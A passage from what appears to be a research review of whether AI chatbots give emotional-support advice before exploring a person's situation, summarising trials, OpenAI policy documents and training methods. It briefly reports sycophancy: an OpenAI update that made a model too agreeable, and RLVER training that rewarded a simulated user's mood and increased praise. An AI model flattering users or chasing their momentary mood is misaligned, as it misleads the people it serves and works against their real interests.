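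The other comparison is more relevant to exploration. For half of the advice group, the model could read the person's demographic details and their answers to questionnaires about their situation. These participants followed its advice 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the other half. Their well-being at follow-up was also 0.05 points higher than the other half's, but no better than the control group's.

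One interpretation is that knowing more about someone leads to more suitable advice, which is the main argument for asking questions first. The effect may be small because all participants had 20 minutes to tell the model about their situation. But people may also be more likely to follow advice from a model that seems to know them, even if the advice is no better. A questionnaire also isn't a conversation, so this result can't show how people would react to being asked questions in one.

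### Repeated use and support apps

People's opinions of a chatbot can change as they keep using it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with a memory of earlier sessions or a summary of their survey answers, and others used one with neither. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Ratings of a single reply may therefore be a poor guide to what people will think after a week.

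Akbulut and colleagues found that, besides giving too much advice, the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation. They saw this second problem in a pilot with 119 people and changed the model's instructions to prevent it. The main study can't show whether advice helped, because participants in every group sought advice and no group talked to a model that only listened.

Trials of purpose-built apps last longer and measure outcomes more directly. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 trial with 486 US students. They gave some of the students an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Two of the researchers worked for the company behind Flourish, and a third advised it and held shares in it.

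Flourish asks users how they feel, talks with them, and then recommends an activity such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group on self-reported positive feelings. They also reported less loneliness and more belonging and resilience, but the app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Several of the positive results were only just statistically significant, so some may be due to chance.

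The app has a conversation with students before it recommends activities, so the trial gives mild support for offering advice after a conversation. It doesn't show that the order mattered, because the control group got no app. The students might have benefited equally from the activities without the conversation, or from the attention alone.

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2025 clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot appeared to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. This trial also tested a product designed for treatment, so it can't show whether a general assistant should ask questions before giving advice.

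### How early advice could fail someone

The table lists five ways that giving advice before exploring the problem could harm a user. Evidence is direct if an experiment compared AI replies that gave advice first with AI replies that explored the problem first, and found the harm more often after early advice. Evidence is indirect if it supports only part of the explanation or concerns human advisers.

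| Possible harm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice | The model suggests a cheerful card to someone who owes their sister an apology. | Indirect |
| Lost disclosure | The conversation turns to the card, and the person never mentions the shouting. | Indirect |
| Overload | Someone who can barely get out of bed receives ten things to do. | Indirect |
| Feeling managed | The person feels that the model is handling them instead of listening. | Indirect |
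| Missed risk | The model offers coping tips and doesn't find out that the person is in danger. | Absent, apart from isolated examples |

Evidence shows that people often act on a model's advice, whatever the stakes, so unsuitable advice can affect what they do. Luettgau and colleagues found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter stopped those from reaching participants. But a safety check can't recognise advice that is harmless in general and wrong for one person, such as a suggestion to send a birthday card.

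Disclosing feelings may be valuable in itself. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. In the five-minute conversations that Shi and colleagues studied, people wrote about 29 words per turn to an AI listener and 21 to a human one. The AI's messages were nearly four times as long as the human listeners', which may have encouraged longer answers. Nobody has tested whether people tell an AI less once it starts giving advice.

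Advice could plausibly overload people because it tends to add tasks. *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (University of Bath, 2025) reports that people and AI chatbots are both far more likely to suggest doing something extra than cutting something out. In the Manchester findings, however, step-by-step suggestions improved people's mood. The number of steps and the person's state probably both matter, and a technique for calming down may be easier to take in than a plan for repairing a family.

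Most of the evidence that advice makes people feel managed comes from research on human relationships, and it may apply less to chatbots. Before their conversations, participants in Shi and colleagues' studies expected an AI to be 1.32 points less judgemental than a human on a seven-point scale.

Missed risk could be the most serious harm, but the evidence on it is the weakest. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo failed to ask about self-harm, but a single reply can't show what happened to the person. Luettgau and colleagues found no extra deterioration in the advice group, but they recruited from the general population and held only one conversation with each person, so their result is weak evidence about someone in a crisis.

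### The missing trial

No known trial has varied only the timing of an AI's advice. Feng came close, but used imagined conversations between friends. The AI experiments varied who wrote the reply, how it was labeled, what the model knew about the person, or whether people had an app.

Such a trial wouldn't need to be unusually large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need roughly

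participants per group = 15.7 / d².

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small, takes about 390 people per group. Luettgau and colleagues recruited almost three times the 780 or so needed for two groups.

The harder part is deciding what to keep the same. If a model asks questions first and uses the answers, its advice will differ from what it would have given at once, so a difference between the groups could come from better advice or from the experience of being asked. A third group could separate the two. Its members would answer questions first but receive advice that the model had written from their opening message alone. If they did no better than people who got advice immediately, while people whose answers shaped the advice did, the benefit of asking would come from the facts that the answers supplied.

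## Attempts to change the behaviour

Developers and researchers have tried to make models give less advice, or give it later, by writing instructions, changing the training and having the model ask the user questions. The results also provide rough evidence about what causes the habit. If an instruction is enough, the model could already do better but didn't by default. If changing the reward in training works where instructions fail, the old reward is more likely to be a cause.

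### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI used this problem to advertise GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) shows two replies to someone having a tough time after failing a test. The first expresses sympathy and then lists six numbered suggestions, such as making a study plan. It apparently came from GPT-4o, judging by a comparison on the website FavTutor. GPT-4.5's three-line reply tells the person that one test doesn't reflect who they are, and asks whether they want to talk about what happened or need a distraction.

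Neither of those options includes help with the test, so a student with a resit next month would have to ask for it. The reply also reassures the person about their abilities before getting any information about them. OpenAI chose the example for a product launch, so it shows which reply the company preferred but doesn't show how often GPT-4.5 replied that way.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) set out a rule for personal decisions. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than answer yes or no. OpenAI said the new behaviour would arrive soon.

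The rule targets verdicts, so it may not reduce problem-solving. A model could comply by asking one question and then giving a long table of pros and cons. The rule could also do harm when a verdict is the right answer. The woman whose husband monitored her phone and timed her shopping trips needed someone to call his behaviour controlling, and a balanced list of reasons to stay or leave could make it look like an ordinary disagreement.

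OpenAI's most detailed instructions are in its Model Spec, a public document that the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI says an earlier version described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". A model could fit that description by opening kindly and then listing six steps, so the description doesn't settle whether a model should explore the user's situation before giving advice. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its overall goals are too broad to determine what a model should do when they conflict.

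Later revisions are more specific. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against language that could isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the assistant, with examples about relationship advice and loneliness, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter when a user's account of a quarrel is doubtful, though a one-sided account isn't always false.

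### What a newer model did

OpenAI's Model Spec can describe behaviour that the models have yet to learn, so its instructions aren't evidence of how the models behave. An OpenAI researcher said on the OpenAI Podcast that the document "often leads where our models actually are today".

GPT-5, released in the same month as the rule on personal decisions, still tended to offer plans. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) tested nine models in English and Chinese. In one scenario, a woman had prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and what the paper calls "optional solution menus". Doubao, a Chinese model, asked whether she had felt as if something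 was stuck in her chest when she forced a smile through dinner.

Lv and colleagues compared replies in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. GPT-5 came last in Chinese and eighth in English, although it was among the best at identifying emotions in the objective tests. This fits the earlier evidence that models often recognise a feeling but respond to it badly.

In the English ratings, GPT-5 came last for matching the user's emotion and for sounding natural, but second for emotion regulation, or helping people manage what they feel. Its solutions may have helped with this even if they sounded mechanical. In Chinese, however, it came second to last for emotion regulation, so the English result may not be reliable.

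The woman hadn't asked for a decision, so OpenAI's August rule did not strictly cover her message. OpenAI also updated the model behind ChatGPT's quick replies that October to better support people in distress. The test shows that a leading model of 2025 could still offer a plan instead of exploring the person's situation, but it does not show that OpenAI's instructions had no effect.

### Instructions that wear off

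Researchers have had some success in changing the behaviour with instructions. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut GPT-4's problem-solving in therapy sessions by almost half, and another prompt made GPT-3.5 ask far more follow-up questions. But an instruction given at the start of a conversation can lose its effect as the conversation gets longer.

In *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) gave two small Llama models real support conversations that were already several turns long. They told each model which of 15 support strategies to use next, and used a classifier to check whether the reply used it. They then tried other prompt layouts, most of which moved older messages from the chat into the opening instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned both models on replies that followed a named strategy. The table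 gives the percentage of replies that used the requested strategy.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 14.4 | 59.4 |
| Best alternative layout | 76.5 | 82.1 |
| Fine-tuned, standard prompt | 93.3 | 94.0 |

The researchers suspected that longer conversations draw a model's attention away from the instruction. Attention here means the numerical weights a model gives to earlier words while it writes the next one. Layouts that raised the weight on the instruction generally made the model follow it more often. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned Llama 2 gave the instruction almost the same weight as it received under the best layout, yet followed it much more often.

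The fine-tuned models' scores may be too high because their training examples came from the same collection as the classifier's, and a shared style of reply may have raised the scores. Both models are also old and small. Still, the Llama 2 result suggests that checking only the first answer is not enough to tell whether putting "listen before you advise" at the top of a prompt works.

### Training a model to vary its strategies

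Some researchers attribute the problem-solving to a broader habit of overusing a few support strategies, whatever the person needs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this *strategy preference bias* in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*. The overused strategy could be advice, reassurance or questions, so reducing the bias doesn't necessarily reduce advice.

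Zhou and colleagues argue that the bias comes from pretraining. On their account, a model learns fully what to do in some situations, partly in others and not at all in the rest, and it falls back on familiar strategies where it has not learned enough. They therefore fine-tuned models on support conversations and then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on how well the model has learned what to do in each situation.

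To measure this, they had the model answer the same point in a conversation ten times. Let c be the share of answers that use the same strategy as the human supporter in the data, and let p(s) be the share that use strategy s. The variety of the answers is their entropy:

e = −Σ p(s) ln p(s).

Entropy is zero when all ten answers use one strategy. With the eight strategies in ESConv, the crowdworker conversations that Shaikh and colleagues also used, it can't exceed ln 8. The reward is

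c + 1 − e / ln 8, if at least one answer is correct,

c + e / ln 8, if none is.

So the reward favours consistency when the model has some ability to identify the right strategy, and variety when it has none. Zhou and colleagues also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The table applies the formula, without this penalty, to invented sets of answers in a case where the human supporter asked a question.

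| Ten answers | Correct share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 6 questions, 4 suggestions | 0.6 | 1.28 |
| 1 question, 9 suggestions | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 2 questions, 4 suggestions, 4 reassurances | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 5 suggestions, 5 reassurances | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| 10 suggestions | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A model that always makes suggestions scores nothing here, which pushes it to try something else. But the third row scores higher than the fourth, despite containing fewer correct answers, because its wrong answers agree. The formula can therefore favour a persistent habit over useful variety once the model has got one answer right.

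The method reduced the bias in practice. In the next table, accuracy is a macro-F1 score out of 100, and a bias closer to zero is better.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B bias | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 8.1 | 2.22 | 7.6 | 2.34 |
| Prompt with two examples | 12.4 | 1.19 | 12.6 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.1 | 1.79 | 21.8 | 1.30 |
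| Fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 1.73 | 22.7 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuning and the new reward | 26.2 | 1.12 | 24.3 | 1.03 |

The new reward lowered Qwen's bias by about a third compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Llama was least biased when the prompt contained two examples, but it then chose the right strategy much less often. Even the best accuracy is low, partly because only the human supporter's choice counted as correct, and professional counsellors often disagree about when to ask a question.

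Three annotators also compared replies from 50 conversations. They found the new method's reply more satisfying in 41% of comparisons and the ordinary reinforcement learning reply in 25%, and judged the rest ties.

These results don't establish that pretraining causes the bias. Zhou and colleagues started from instruction-trained versions of Qwen and Llama, so a model's uncertainty about a situation could have come from any earlier stage of training. To test their explanation, they would have to measure the same uncertainty in the base models and check whether it predicts the bias after training.

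### Rewarding how a conversation ends

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded whole conversations based on how a simulated user felt at the end. Earlier comparisons of training stages couldn't show the effect of such a reward, because every model in them had learned from judgements of single replies.

DeepSeek-V3 played the user, with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply it reasoned about how its character would feel, updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 and wrote the next message. A conversation lasted up to ten turns. Its reward was

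final emotion score / 100.

A conversation that ended with a score of 80 therefore received a reward of 0.8, however much advice it contained. A question that didn't immediately improve the user's mood could still increase the reward if the user's answer led to a better reply later.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios. With each of two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, they trained one version to write out its reasoning before replying and another to reply directly. Before this training, the model averaged 13.3 out of 100 on a test with similar simulated users. After PPO, the reasoning version averaged 79.2 and the direct version 61.7. After GRPO, the averages were 72.0 and 68.3.

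The two PPO versions also improved in different ways. An AI judge rated the reasoning version higher for empathic depth (3.56) and insight into what the user needed (3.44), and the direct version higher for crafting solutions (3.77). Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that can't first reason about the user's feelings compensates with concrete suggestions. The earlier comparison of DeepSeek's models fits this idea, since R1, which was trained to reason, gave less unrequested advice than V3.

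But Wang and colleagues also told the reasoning version to consider emotionally intelligent strategies and the direct version to be brief and casual. Some of the difference may come from those instructions.

The training seems to have added empathy more than it removed advice. On a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy), the model started near the solution end, and the reasoning version trained with PPO finished at +4.08. The count of deep empathy in its replies rose from 0.8 to 6.53. The count for advice never exceeded 1.1 in any version, so the training had little advice to remove.

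Early in training, the simulated user's score fell by about four points on average when the model gave advice. By the end, advice from the reasoning version raised the score. The model had apparently learned to give better advice or to time it better. The early drop doesn't show that advice was the wrong choice, because the model was bad at nearly everything at first, including empathy.

Wang and colleagues got worse results when they trained models with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted fewer suggestions. On the original test, the reasoning version scored 66.4 and the direct version only 19.8. The reasoning version also became worse at crafting solutions. Wang and colleagues think that most of its conversations never got far enough for advice to be appropriate, so it had little chance to practise giving it.

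RLVER changed a small model's leaning towards solutions by training it with a new reward, so that leaning isn't fixed by pretraining. It remains unclear whether judging single replies had caused the leaning, because Wang and colleagues changed what they rewarded as well as when, replacing raters' preferences with a user's mood.

Rewarding a model for improving a user's mood is also risky. Praise became much more common during the training, and it could easily leave someone who shouted at their sister feeling better and less willing to apologise. Nils and Rimé found that feeling better isn't the same as recovering. The same kind of simulated user supplied both the reward and the main test, so the scores can't show whether a real person would have been better off the next day.

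### Guessing what each person wants

A model might give everyone similar replies because it doesn't take account of who they are. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer this from the conversation. They first fine-tuned a model on ESConv. The model then wrote a reply, summarised the user's personality, situation and emotions, and rewrote the reply to suit them. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the rewritten version, so that it would produce such replies without the extra steps.

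Fifty undergraduates rated conversations with different versions of a Llama 3 8B model. They rated the versions with this training higher than the fine-tuned one, most clearly for being engaging, helpful and informative.

However, users didn't choose which replies the model was trained to prefer. Apart from some filtering, a reply counted as better because the model had rewritten it. If the model wrongly assumed that the person with the silent sister likes practical plans, the training could teach it to send them a plan with more confidence. Personality also can't settle what someone wants on a particular day, since a person who usually likes plans may still want company three weeks after a funeral.

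### Asking the person

The model can avoid some of that guesswork by asking what the person wants. Suppose it answers the message about the sister with a sentence of sympathy, then asks whether the person wants to work out what to do about Sunday or talk about the months since June. The person replies that they don't know, and that they've bought a card but can't write in it.

The user hasn't chosen either option, but has revealed that there is already a card and that something is stopping them. Offering the same choice again would be useless. The model could instead ask what they would write if they knew she would read it. If they answer that they would say sorry for shouting at her beside the grave, the model can help with an apology, which it had no basis to suggest at the start.

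This exchange required two short messages from the person. Many chatbot users seem willing to do that much, since those surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues valued being asked what help they wanted. But they may not welcome the question every time. Someone who talks to the same chatbot about their father every evening for a month will soon find it impersonal to be asked each time whether they want to be heard or helped.

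By the earlier calculation, a question is worth asking only if the risk of guessing wrong outweighs the annoyance of being asked, so the questions should stop at some point. If the first answer cuts that risk from 42% to, say, 10%, a second question about what the person wants is worth asking only if it is less than a quarter as annoying as the first could acceptably have been.

People also may not know what they want until they start talking. An either-or question then gives them another decision to make. A question such as "What happened at the funeral?" is easier to answer because they already know what happened, and their answer may show whether they want advice.

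When someone urgently needs practical help, the model should give it before asking a question. If the sister texts at 5:40 to ask whether the user is coming at six, the model should first draft a reply, and then it can ask how the user feels about going. Someone who has swallowed too many pills needs to be told immediately to call emergency services. Feng's students didn't value questions that came after advice, but a badly placed question is better than a reply that arrives too late.

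Developers also have a reason to want assistants to ask fewer questions, because people use the same assistants for work. In March 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking partly for delivering what people ask for "with less back and forth". This helps with a spreadsheet task, but if the preference carries over to a conversation about a funeral, the model will respond without finding out what happened.

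### When the remedy becomes a habit

Efforts to make models more supportive can replace lists of advice with stock phrases repeated after every message, which give users no more reason to feel heard. Ye and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on support conversations kept using openings such as "It sounds like..." and "I'm sorry to hear that...". In RLVER, models trained without reasoning tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

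Fine-tuning isn't the only cause of this, because models that hadn't been fine-tuned had routines too. Ye and colleagues found that 91% of the two-word sequences in Llama's replies were distinct after fine-tuning on ESConv, compared with 73% before. Short replies raise that figure, so it doesn't prove the replies were more varied, but it doesn't suggest that training made them more repetitive overall either.

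Models can also do the reverse of premature problem-solving and use supportive language where nobody needs it. One of van Nuenen's models answered a practical question about splitting the rent with talk of boundaries, as if the question were an emotional one.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused a related problem. OpenAI said in its August statement that the update had made its model too agreeable, so it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what was helpful. The company also changed how it used feedback and said it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment.

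OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone in 2026. It said a February update made replies "more measured and grounded", a March one cut caveats and overly declarative phrasing, and a May one produced fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. It attributed the March changes to user feedback. OpenAI didn't mention therapeutic language in describing any of the three updates, so the descriptions aren't evidence that users had complained about it. The May update would make a plan shorter and less like a checklist, but the model could still offer one before asking any questions.

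To catch overcorrection, researchers need to test a remedy on people who want practical help as well as on people who want comfort. Wang and colleagues checked that RLVER hadn't badly damaged their model's mathematics, coding or ability to follow instructions. A model could pass those checks and still offer only comfort to someone who has lost their job and needs to know which bill to pay first.
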